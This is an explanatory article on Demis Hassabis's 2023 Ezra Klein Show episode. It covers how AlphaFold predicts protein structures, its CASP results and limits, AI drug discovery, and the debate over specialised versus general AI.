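# Demis Hassabis on The Ezra Klein Show (2023): AlphaFold, AI for science and AGI risk

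## What was the episode, and what did it ask?

*A.I. Could Solve Some of Humanity's Hardest Problems. It Already Has* is a New York Times podcast interview with Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory. It came out on 11 July 2023 as an episode of The Ezra Klein Show, and The New York Times lists it at 88 minutes. The host, Ezra Klein, is a political journalist who co-founded the news site Vox and has been a columnist at the newspaper since 2021. The second half of the title refers to AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids.

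Klein explains his reason for the interview in the published description. He writes that since the release of ChatGPT, huge amounts of attention and funding had gone to chatbots, which learn from material people produced and work by predicting the next word. He finds them "hilarious and eerie and at times dangerous". His opening question is what would happen if developers built AI systems to solve the hardest problems facing humanity, instead of systems "that mimic humans". His main evidence that they could is AlphaFold, which by 2022 had predicted the shapes of some 200 million proteins. He also cites DeepMind's nuclear fusion work and Isomorphic Labs, a spin-off that develops AI tools for drug discovery.

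Klein says he asked Hassabis how AlphaFold works, what other kinds of problems the same approach might solve, and what "an alternative pathway for A.I. development" might be. The first question is technical, and the second is at least partly so. The third also depends on what companies and governments choose to fund.

The description ends with two articles and three books. One article is "The Curse of Recursion", a paper by Ilia Shumailov and five colleagues on model collapse, the loss of quality when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models. The other is Billy Perrigo's profile of Hassabis in Time magazine. The books, which Hassabis recommended, are *The Fabric of Reality* by the physicist David Deutsch and two science fiction novels, Greg Egan's *Permutation City* and Iain M. Banks's *Consider Phlebas*. Deutsch's book fits what Hassabis has said about himself elsewhere.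 *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) is a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. They discuss the questions that drew Hassabis to science as a child, such as what time and gravity are, and Hassabis says that information may be more fundamental to physics than matter or energy.

This account does not use the newspaper's transcript, and it attributes to the episode only what the published description or independent commentary supports. For example, the release date also appears in a blog post by Currier (2023), who reproduced the start of the description two days after the release. Hassabis's views come from other interviews, talks and articles, each named and dated in the text. Several date from after 2023, and he may have put things differently to Klein.

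Without the transcript, we can't tell what Hassabis answered, how hard Klein pressed him, or what either man thought of the two listed articles. Klein's description also doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do the full range of cognitive tasks people can, or its dangers. The subject probably came up, since the title of Perrigo's profile includes "Now He's Urging Caution", but we don't know for how long or in what terms. A later podcast interview with Hassabis, on "the Path From Chatbots to A.G.I.", covers existential risk, and its notes list Klein's episode as additional listening, though that could be only because the guest is the same.

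### The moment: ChatGPT and the Google merger

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a little over seven months before the episode. OpenAI (2022) introduced it as a free research preview of a model that could answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes and reject inappropriate requests. According to an account Willison (2023) posted on his blog, some employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced that it had reached a million users within five days.

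On 20 April 2023 Google merged its two main AI research groups: DeepMind, the London company it had bought in 2014, and the Brain team in Google Research. Hassabis took charge of the combined unit. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race. The two groups had competed for attention and resources. *Google has merged its DeepMind subsidiary with Google Research's Brain division*, published by Data Center Dynamics, reported that DeepMind usually leaned towards long-term research, while Brain put more weight on commercial use. DeepMind's founders had wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's, which Google refused in 2021. Google had also increasingly pushed DeepMind to release products.

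Hassabis (2023), in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, gave his staff a loftier reason for the merger, writing that combining the teams would speed progress towards a world in which AI helps solve humanity's biggest challenges. He also promised products that would improve the lives of billions of people. The episode came out less than twelve weeks later, and Klein's description doesn't mention the merger. Klein was asking about an alternative to chatbots, and Hassabis was the scientist best known for one, AlphaFold. He was also the executive Google had just chosen to help it catch up in the chatbot race.

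### From games to proteins

Hassabis came to AI through games. The Royal Society's *Sir Demis Hassabis CBE FREng FRS awarded Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (2024) describes him as a child chess prodigy who programmed the simulation game Theme Park at 17, earned a computer science degree at Cambridge, founded the video game company Elixir Studios and later completed a PhD in cognitive neuroscience at University College London. His doctoral research on memory and imagination showed that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that memory depends on, also had trouble imagining new scenes. He has said that he studied the brain partly to find ideas for algorithms.

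Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. In a conversation at Stanford University (McDowell, 2026), he recalled the business plan they took to investors: "step one, solve intelligence, step two, use it to solve everything else". People were confused, he said, "but we really meant it". Solving intelligence meant building AGI. He used "everything else" to mean the big questions in science and medicine, although he now takes it to cover much more.

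DeepMind began with games because a game has a clear score and a program can practise it safely and endlessly. Its early work combined two techniques that were usually used separately at the time.

Deep learning means training a neural network with many layers. Such a network is a long series of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers, billions in the largest systems. In the basic form of training, a computer feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error. After enough examples, the network can often handle cases that were not in its training data, even though no programmer wrote rules for them.

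In reinforcement learning, the system acts, a score goes up or down, and training makes the actions that led to higher scores more likely, so the system doesn't need a list of right answers. Hassabis said at Stanford that researchers had mostly tried the method on toy problems before DeepMind's work.

The first test was Pong, the Atari bat-and-ball game from the 1970s. DeepMind's system received only the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen, so it had no direct information about the ball's position or speed. It kept losing 21–0 to the game's built-in opponent for what felt to Hassabis like six months, though it may have been two. Meanwhile, the company's couple of million dollars was running out. Then the system won a point, then a lot of points, then whole games. Deep learning found patterns in the pixels, and reinforcement learning used them to choose moves.

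Go, the ancient Asian board game, had always been the goal. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 using rules of thumb written by people and a brute-force search through possible moves. That method had never worked for Go, where every piece has the same value and strong players rely on patterns and intuition. Go also has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, too many to search. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned a model of which moves were plausible and searched only the most promising ones. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. In the second game it played the now-famous Move 37, which was outside usual human strategy.

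Hassabis told the Stanford audience that he had been waiting for an AI system to come up with something novel before using AI for science, and that the AlphaFold project began as soon as the team got back from Seoul. Hassabis and Manyika (2024) likewise say that the turn to biology came after AlphaGo, when the methods seemed to be in place. Protein folding was at the top of the list. Hassabis had been interested in it since he was a student at Cambridge, where a friend talked about it obsessively over table football in the pub.

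In his description, Klein calls Hassabis "the leading architect behind AlphaFold", which is generous to him. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave Hassabis and his DeepMind colleague John Jumper a quarter each of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction. The other half went to David Baker for computational protein design. The Nobel Prize website's facts page, *Demis Hassabis*, credits Hassabis and Jumper together with presenting AlphaFold2, the version Klein is writing about, in 2020.

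On the day of the award, Hassabis told Adam Smith of the same website by telephone that he had worked on AI all his life because it could become the ultimate tool for scientists (*Demis Hassabis*, 2024). He has since moved closer to scientific work. In August 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he was giving up the chief executive's title to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and would spend more time at Isomorphic Labs.

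### Specialised systems, general systems and AGI

AlphaFold and ChatGPT both rest on deep learning, but the important difference for Klein's question is the range of tasks they can handle. AlphaFold is a specialised system, built for a single kind of problem. AlphaGo is too, so neither can do the other's job of predicting protein shapes or playing Go. A general system is meant to handle many kinds of task. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call much the same thing "general-purpose AI".

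The best-known general systems are large language models, the neural networks that companies build chatbots on. Developers train such a model on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and training raises the probability of the one the writer used. To produce an answer, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats. One model has so many uses because its training text covers subjects such as chemistry, law, cookery and computer code, and it has to learn something about each subject to predict the text better.

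Klein's phrase "mimic humans" is a fair description of this stage of training but fits the finished product less well. Already in 2022, OpenAI described ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions. That extra training used reinforcement learning, with scores based on people's judgements of the answers. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

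AGI would be a general system with every human ability, though Hassabis's definition has varied slightly. In 2024, he and Manyika described a system that can do almost any cognitive task at a human level. In their 2026 conversation, he said it must have all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, because the brain is the only proof so far that general intelligence is possible. He also suggested a test, which very few people could pass, of training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

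Under these definitions, Klein's "alternative pathway" fits awkwardly with the 2010 plan, which put the general system first and the scientific problems second. AlphaFold reversed that order, as a specialised system that made a major advance in biology while AGI was still a goal. Klein was in effect asking whether AI developers should build more systems like it. Hassabis has also kept to the original plan. He told Manyika he had no doubt that foundation models, the large general models that include those behind chatbots, would form the backbone of any future AGI, though he would not be surprised if a few more breakthroughs were needed.

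## How does AlphaFold work, and does it support the episode's title?

The second half of the title, "It Already Has", rests mainly on AlphaFold and refers to the problem of protein folding. Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells. Each one is a chain built from 20 standard kinds of amino acid, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do, such as which other molecules it can bind to. Reading the letters is now cheap, but finding a single structure by experiment takes months to years, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), the paper that describes AlphaFold 2.

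A computer can't try every shape a protein might take. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) cited Levinthal's paradox, which starts from an estimate that a typical protein has about 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, or conformations. A machine checking a trillion shapes a second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10³⁰ of them. Yet proteins fold within milliseconds, so they can't be trying shapes at random. Hassabis said the energy of the different shapes must guide the chain towards the right one.

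Researchers had tried two main ways around this. One was to simulate the physical forces on the chain, but that takes too much computation even for moderate-sized proteins. The other was to look for clues in evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one can spoil the fit unless the other changes too, so the two positions tend to change together as the protein evolves. Positions that vary together across related proteins are therefore probably close in space, even if they are far apart along the chain. AlphaFold 2 uses these evolutionary clues in a neural network with some geometry and physics built into its design.

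### From a sequence to a shape

AlphaFold 2 takes the protein's sequence and searches large databases for related sequences. One database covers 2.2 billion sequences. It lines up the related sequences in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with a row for each protein and a column for each position in the chain. If experimenters have already solved the structure of a similar protein, the network can also use that structure.

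The first part of the network, the Evoformer, works on two tables at once. One is the alignment. The other holds a set of numbers for every pair of positions in the chain, describing how the two positions relate. In each of the Evoformer's 48 blocks, the alignment updates the pair table, and the pair table influences how the network processes the alignment.

The pair table must also be geometrically possible. If position A is 5 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) from B, and B is 5 Å from C, then A can't be more than 10 Å from C. The team built this idea into the network by having it update each pair using the other two sides of the triangles it belongs to.

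The structure module then converts the tables into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves and turns them in steps. It can adjust every part at the same time because it lets the chain break along the way. The network also predicts the angles of the side chains, the parts that differ from one amino acid to another. At the end, a standard physics program repairs impossible bonds. Jumper and colleagues found that this last step made the structures tidier but no more accurate.

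The network feeds its results back into itself and runs again, a process the team calls recycling. To see how a structure develops, they extracted 192 intermediate structures over four passes through the network's 48 blocks. For one bacterial protein, the network reached the final shape within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, it kept rearranging the pieces through nearly its full depth.

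AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score, which estimates how accurate that part of the predicted structure is. The team checked the scores on 10,795 protein chains that were newer than anything in the training data, and found a correlation of 0.76 with true accuracy. The scores help biologists decide which parts of a prediction to trust before spending money on an experiment.

The team trained AlphaFold on structures that experimenters had deposited in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, up to April 2018. The main error measure lines up the predicted and true structures at each amino acid in turn and penalises atoms that are out of place. The team also hid some of the letters in the alignments and trained the network to fill them in, a technique they took from a language model called BERT. So Klein's contrast between systems that predict words and systems that solve problems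 is less sharp than it looks.

### The blind test

The main evidence that AlphaFold works comes from CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, which John Moult has run every two years since 1994. Participants receive the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have just solved or are still solving. The structures aren't public yet, so teams can't look up the answers. They submit predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the experimental results.

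DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in the 14th round of CASP, which ran from May to July 2020 and had 146 entries. On 87 protein domains, or sections of proteins that the assessors score separately, its median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. AlphaFold's typical error was therefore less than the width of a carbon atom, which is about 1.4 Å. With all atoms included, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å. On CASP's summed ranking score, AlphaFold 2 got 244.0 and the runner-up 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, a 2025 review. The runner-up was the group of David Baker, who later shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis and Jumper.

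Hassabis said that predictions had to be accurate to within about 1 Å to be useful to experimenters, and that the CASP organisers declared the problem solved. The result deserves most of that praise, but a median error of 0.96 Å means that many predictions were less accurate than that. The measure also leaves out the worst-fitting 5% of each structure, which removes some experimental errors but, as Jumper and colleagues acknowledge, sometimes removes AlphaFold's real mistakes too. They also tested the system on 3,144 more recent protein chains with no close match in the training data, and the median error was 1.46 Å. That is still very good, since these were whole chains and the figure includes mistakes in how the domains fit together.

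### Training on its own predictions

Far more protein sequences are known than experimental structures, so the team trained AlphaFold partly on its own predictions, a method called self-distillation. They first trained a network on experimental structures and used it to predict structures for 355,993 sequences that had none. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from the high-confidence predictions and 25% from experimental structures. They also cropped the proteins and thinned out the sequence alignments, which made it hard for the new network to reproduce the first one's predictions. The procedure improved accuracy considerably.

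That seems to conflict with "The Curse of Recursion", the paper on Klein's reading list, whose subtitle is "Training on Generated Data Makes Models Forget". A toy example illustrates model collapse. Suppose one word appears only once in a 1,000-word text. A model that copies the word frequencies perfectly and writes 1,000 new words will, by chance, leave that word out about 37% of the time. If it does, a second model trained only on the new text will never use the word, and neither will any model after it.

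Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved for simple models of this kind that the number of rounds before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it appeared in the original text. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) describes a fairly simple remedy from later work, in which researchers kept some of the original human data and added generated data to it instead of replacing it.

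AlphaFold's training already followed that advice, since a quarter of the examples were still experimental structures. The network was also retrained only once, while the collapse results concern many rounds of retraining. The protein sequences came from nature, so only their shapes were machine-made. Any of these facts might explain why the network improved.

The confidence filter removes many wrong answers, but it also removes the proteins that AlphaFold handles badly, which are likely to be the unusual ones. Model collapse begins with the loss of unusual cases, so a team that filtered by confidence repeatedly, with no fresh experimental data, could end up with a network that was very confident about a shrinking range of proteins. Jumper and colleagues report the benefit of the whole procedure, which doesn't show how much came from the filter and how much from the experimental data. The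 two papers are compatible, because a model can learn from its own output if something outside the model keeps correcting it, as the Protein Data Bank did for AlphaFold.

### What AlphaFold solved

Klein's figure of 200 million proteins counts predicted structures. Experimenters had determined about 170,000 structures by the time DeepMind trained AlphaFold, so there are now more than 1,000 predictions for each of those experimental structures. The 170,000 include repeats, and Jumper and colleagues put the number of unique proteins at around 100,000. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) noted that even for human proteins, decades of experiments had covered only 17% of the amino acids. They then applied AlphaFold to nearly all human proteins.

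DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute put the predictions in a free database. By December 2024, Hassabis said, more than two million researchers in 190 countries had used AlphaFold. Their projects included enzymes that digest plastic and the structure of the nuclear pore, the gateway into a cell's nucleus. He also said that AlphaFold had "folded all 200M+ proteins known to science", which is an overstatement. AlphaFold predicted the proteins' shapes, with varying confidence, and billions of protein sequences are known, according to his own team's paper.

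The episode's title is fair if "humanity's hardest problems" means hard scientific problems. Predicting protein structures from sequences had been an open problem for about 50 years, and AlphaFold solved most of it. The cell biologist James Rothman wrote of a half-century-old dream come true, which was not much of an exaggeration (Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*).

Structure prediction is only one part of the folding problem, as Jumper and colleagues say. Another part is how a protein chain folds into its shape. AlphaFold predicts the final structure, but the intermediate structures inside the network are successive guesses, and there is no reason to expect them to match the steps a real protein goes through. Klein's description also refers to the hardest problems *facing* humanity, which suggests problems like disease and energy. AlphaFold can help researchers work on some of these,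 but it hasn't solved any.

AlphaFold 2 has limits even at predicting shapes. Its accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 related sequences, which is a problem for proteins with few known relatives. It is also much less accurate on chains that get their shape mainly from contact with different chains. Some stretches of protein are disordered, meaning they have no fixed shape, so no software could describe them properly with a single structure.

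Other proteins move between several shapes as they work. AlphaFold 2 learned to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, which is usually a snapshot of one shape. In the 2025 podcast episode *Artificial intelligence is transforming how we discover and develop new medicines*, Dattani and Trefethen discuss the biologist Claus Wilke's argument that AI has done best on problems that were already relatively tractable and had plenty of data. Dattani says that progress so far is mainly on proteins dissolved in water, and that proteins that move or sit in a membrane remain unsolved.

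Changing one letter in a protein's sequence barely changes the alignment, so AlphaFold may predict nearly the same shape even when the mutation would severely impair the real protein. In 2023, DeepMind published separate work on predicting whether such mutations are harmful.

Credit for AlphaFold belongs to many more people than Hassabis. John Jumper is the first of 34 authors on the AlphaFold 2 paper, and Hassabis is the last. They received equal shares of the Nobel Prize, but the rules allow at most three winners, so the prize could not include the rest of the team or the thousands of experimenters who filled the Protein Data Bank. AlphaFold could not have been trained without their data.

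### From structures to medicines

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, but AlphaFold 2 predicted the protein's structure without the drug attached. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include many drugs. A chemist can use it to see how a candidate medicine might fit into its target protein. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) points out that the chemist also needs to know how strongly the molecule binds, because one that fits can still bind too weakly to be useful.

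Isomorphic Labs' newer system, its drug design engine, also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind. In February 2026 the company said the engine was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of how small molecules fit into proteins. This is the company's own result on a computer benchmark, and Isomorphic has yet to show that the engine produces drugs that work in people.

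Isomorphic's medicines have moved more slowly than its software. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had cancer drugs in preclinical testing, the stage before human trials, and hoped to start clinical trials by the end of the year. On 17 November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new funding and "positive preclinical results" in cancer and immunology. Hassabis, who also runs Isomorphic, said the money would help drive its first programmes "towards clinical trials". Five years after its founding, the company had still not announced a trial in people. Investors still backed it, and the round brought its total funding to $7.7 billion. Less than a week later, Robinson (2026), in *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery*, reported a new cancer partnership with the drug company MSD.

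Other companies are further ahead, but AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* found that no drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration as of October 2026. The closest, zasocitinib, was due for a decision in early 2027, and people disagree about whether it counts as an AI discovery.

Compared with that record, Hassabis's best-known forecast about medicine looks very ambitious. In April 2025 he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that AI might one day help cure all disease, "maybe within the next decade or so", and added, "I don't see why not." He hedged the forecast but meant it as a real possibility. In CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, he reasoned that designing one drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI could perhaps cut the time to months or even weeks.

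Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who writes about the drug industry, had given the main reason for doubt some years earlier in a Chemistry World column, *Why AlphaFold won’t revolutionise drug discovery*. He called AlphaFold's success impressive but said that some headlines had misunderstood it and that harder problems remained. *a primer on why computational predictive toxicology is hard*, an essay from 2024, quotes him as saying that no existing AI system reduces the risk of a drug failing in trials because it is toxic or because its makers chose the wrong target. Better protein structures don't help much with either problem. A drug can fit its protein perfectly and still fail because the protein turns out not to drive the disease, or because the drug does something harmful elsewhere in the body.

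The trials themselves are slow too. The three phases of human testing take roughly two to seven years in total, based on typical durations that AIAIAI.FYI takes from the FDA. About 70% of drugs pass the first phase, 33% the second and 25 to 30% the third, so only 6 or 7 in 100 that start get through all three. AI could raise those odds by producing better candidates, which would be very valuable. But Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues that timelines won't shrink until someone also fixes the operational and regulatory bottlenecks. Researchers also use trials to learn what a drug does in the human body, and much of that knowledge doesn't exist yet for an AI system to learn from.

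The strongest argument for Hassabis's forecast assumes AI much more capable than AlphaFold. Dattani and Trefethen describe the view, common in San Francisco, that hundreds of millions of AI agents could soon reason about biology and work out the fewest experiments needed to prevent illness. If that happens, AI might get much better at choosing drug targets and predicting toxicity, and Lowe's objection would be much weaker. But new drugs would still have to go through clinical trials. Even if Isomorphic doses its first patient in early 2027 and everything goes well, seven years of clinical development would produce one drug for one disease in 2034.

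## Should AI be aimed at scientific problems instead of chatbots?

Klein gave his own answer that summer on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. He told the host, Rob Wiblin, that the kinds of AI we get will depend heavily on which ones win customers quickly and look profitable. Chatbots have an obvious route to huge profits, for example inside search engines, so investors find them much more interesting than systems like AlphaFold. Klein counted this as a harm already under way, because he thought the scientific systems could do more good. Competition makes the problem worse, since companies are racing each other, as are the United States and China, and anyone who wants to slow down is told that a rival will get ahead.

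Klein also doubted that chatbots were good for society even when they worked. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech without regard for whether it is true, and Klein thought chatbots were ideal for producing it. He had asked one for a college application essay about a car accident in his childhood. It wrote an amazing essay about how he took up martial arts and worked at a hospital with other crash survivors, but none of it had happened. The example is a little unfair, since he gave the chatbot one sentence and it had to invent the rest. His larger worry was that such easily produced text would make it harder for everyone to find anything worth reading.

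Klein admitted that he had no finished policy. He would stop companies from making money with AI that manipulates consumers, and he would spend much more public money on AI for problems that matter to the public but have no business model. He wanted the government to hire several hundred AI experts, who might build models themselves. He also suggested that a government could publish a list of scientific problems and offer a billion-dollar prize for an AI system that solved one. It bothered him that, as far as he knew, nobody had paid DeepMind for AlphaFold, although he acknowledged that the company had probably benefited indirectly.

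Prizes would change the incentives, but they pay only after someone succeeds, so competitors would need a lot of their own money. That favours companies the size of Google. The government would also have to define success precisely in advance, which is hard for many important problems.

### The case for staying narrow

Klein conceded that if AGI arrived, it would outdo all the specialised systems by so much that the time spent on them would look wasted. But he doubted AGI was coming soon, and he said a world without it would want many more specialised systems. His argument therefore gets weaker the sooner one expects AGI.

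Wiblin added that a model that is extremely good at folding proteins and can do nothing else is unlikely to act on its own in dangerous ways, so people could get a great deal of good from such systems at much lower risk. Klein said this was his gut view too.

The episode seems to have drawn little written comment, but one listener took the same lesson from it. In *Specific vs. General Artificial Intelligence*, a short post on the blog MacSparky, David Sparks wrote that he enjoyed the focus on specific problems. He thought a more general AI would be useful one day, but for now he preferred smaller projects that stay confined to their problems while people work out what AI means for them. The Times technology podcast Hard Fork also recommended the episode in February 2024, without comment, in the notes to its own Hassabis interview.

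The safety argument holds for AlphaFold, which takes in a sequence and gives back a shape, but it doesn't cover every system with a narrow purpose. In another example, Klein imagined an investment fund that builds an AI system to make as much money as possible, feeds it market data, connects it to various tools and turns it loose. He found that system alarming even though it has a single goal. For safety, what a system can act on matters at least as much as how many subjects it covers.

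### What Hassabis would have preferred

Hassabis agrees with more of this than you might expect, given his job. In 2025 he told The Guardian that, if he'd had his way, AI would have stayed in the lab for longer and he would have "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". When the interviewer Cleo Abram read the remark back to him in April 2026, he stood by it, according to an unofficial transcript on Versolexis. He said that scientists would ideally have built AGI slowly and rigorously in a shared research effort, even if that took one or two decades longer. In the meantime, he said, specialised systems using some of the same algorithms could have delivered cancer cures, new materials or new energy sources.

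Hassabis's goal was AGI, but he also wanted specialised systems that would provide benefits along the way. In the Stanford conversation that McDowell published, Hassabis said chatbots changed the plan. He hadn't expected transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to master language so well just by learning from the internet. Once they did, companies had a product they could improve with engineering and money. He also told the students that the field has too few clear benefits to show the public, and that "there should be 20 AlphaFolds."

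Hassabis sees some benefits in the commercial race. He told Abram that it speeds up progress, and that the public can use systems only three to six months behind those in the labs, which lets society adjust gradually. Millions of users also find faults that a company's own testers would miss. These are real benefits, but finding faults this way mainly helps chatbots, because people who use a model to summarise documents aren't testing whether it can predict the effects of a mutation.

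### Did chatbots take resources from science?

The blogger Philipp Dubach, in *Do Not Disturb My Circles*, argues that they did. He estimates that AlphaFold 2 cost under $1 million to train, against roughly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. His inputs, 128 chips for 11 days at $32 an hour each, give about $1.1 million, but that hardly affects the comparison. OpenAI spent $2.3 billion in 2024 running its models for users, or more than $6 million a day.

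The AlphaFold figure leaves out failed experiments, years of salaries and the decades of laboratory work that filled the Protein Data Bank. Even so, the low cost weakens the argument that chatbots deprived science of computing power. If a system as good as AlphaFold takes so little computing power to train, a company like Google could train many without giving up its chatbot. Dubach partly accepts this, writing that the bottleneck "was never money" and that the important question is who works on what.

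His evidence about people is mixed. He cites Stanford figures showing that 70% of new AI PhDs took private sector jobs in 2023, up from about 20% two decades earlier. ChatGPT was only a year old at the end of 2023, so it can't explain much of that rise, and a private sector job can still be scientific work, as at Isomorphic Labs. Hassabis is a better example. He had spent most of his time at DeepMind on research, and after ChatGPT he became responsible for all of Google's AI, including its consumer products. When Abram described the change that way, Hassabis said that was how it felt from the inside.

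The usual reply is that chatbot revenue pays for the research. Hassabis made a broader argument in the *Demis Hassabis* telephone interview on the day of his Nobel Prize. He said the work needs a lot of expensive computers, "so why not tap into private sector" to pay for them. Some money from the chatbot companies reaches science. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026) reported that Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, had bought the drug discovery start-up Coefficient Bio for about $400 million.

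Dubach answers with the history of Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T. Its scientists invented the transistor and the laser while the monopoly shielded them from competition. After the government broke up AT&T in 1984, the research staff fell from about 1,300 to 500 by 2002. He argues that DeepMind was similarly protected because Google's search advertising funded it and nobody needed a product by the next quarter. AlphaFold 2 supports his argument, since DeepMind built it before chatbots brought in significant revenue.

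But chatbots threatened the search business that had sheltered DeepMind. Hassabis told Fortune, "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*). Google merged its laboratories partly to pool the computing power it needed to compete. Dubach is probably right that the old arrangement was better for science at DeepMind, but it's much less clear that Google could have kept it after ChatGPT, whatever Hassabis wanted.

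### Which problems suit AI?

A simpler reason there aren't 20 AlphaFolds may be that few problems are as suitable as protein structure. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, gave a test for suitability in Sequoia Capital's 2025 podcast *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*. He asks whether there is a fast evaluator (a way to score a proposed answer) that researchers trust. With a good evaluator, an AI system can try far more ideas than a person could, and it doesn't matter that most of them are bad.

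AlphaFold had a clear objective, to match the structure that experimenters would find. It also had CASP's blind test and the Protein Data Bank to learn from, though that archive was small by machine-learning standards. Hassabis said at Stanford that most people had expected to wait another 10 or 20 years for enough data and the right algorithms. Other problems compare with protein structure as follows.

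| Problem | What counts as success | What AI can learn from | How long a check takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Matching the experimental structure | Known structures in the Protein Data Bank | Months, in a CASP round |
| Hurricane track | Matching the storm's real path | Decades of weather records | Days |
| Mathematical proof | Every step follows from earlier ones | Existing mathematics | About a day, even for a huge computer-readable proof |
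| New medicine | Patients improve without serious harm | Patchy data on the human body | Years of clinical trials |

Many problems fall in between. A computer model can score a proposed new material, but Kohli says researchers must check the result in the real world unless they trust the model completely. DeepMind's AlphaGenome predicts whether a change to a single letter of DNA is harmful. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, asked Hassabis through Abram how soon AI could reliably find the exact change behind a patient's disease. He said AlphaGenome probably wasn't good enough yet, and that diseases caused by several mutations together were even harder.

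Some of the public's biggest problems have no agreed measure of success. People disagree about what makes a school system good, for instance, so no prize committee could define what it would take to win. Klein's billion-dollar prizes would work best on problems that, like protein folding, already have an agreed measure.

Public money could do more by paying for the kinds of resources AlphaFold relied on, a free public archive of experimental results and an independent test, in other fields. A company would not have built either one to sell. Even if private companies then trained the models, this would serve Klein's aim at least as well as a government chatbot laboratory, and it would help academic groups as well as Google.

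### Hurricanes and the Riemann hypothesis

Hurricane forecasting is a good test of Klein's argument because it is a problem facing humanity. Tropical cyclones have killed more than 700,000 people in the past 50 years, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026). DeepMind's forecasting model is a specialised neural network trained on decades of archived weather data. Conventional models calculate the physics of the atmosphere on supercomputers, while DeepMind's can produce a forecast in minutes on ordinary AI hardware, as TechSpot reported.

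In September 2026 the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reviewed the season so far in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Up to 6 September, DeepMind's model had predicted storm tracks better than any other publicly available model in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. For the second year running, it also beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts at most lead times, by as much as 30% at five days. DeepMind says the model can give an extra day of warning, and has released it for anyone to use.

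The model only matched the official forecasts of storm strength, and a method that blends several models did better than both. Its forecasts also shifted more than human forecasters' do. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error, but its forecasts jumped around while the official one moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Officials deciding whether to evacuate an island need a steady forecast, and average error doesn't measure steadiness, so even a clear score may leave out something people need.

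This is still strong support for Klein's side, because a specialised system is helping with a deadly problem and did not require AGI.

The best evidence against Klein's view comes from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. Claude is a large language model, the kind of system that Klein thought was drawing effort away from science.

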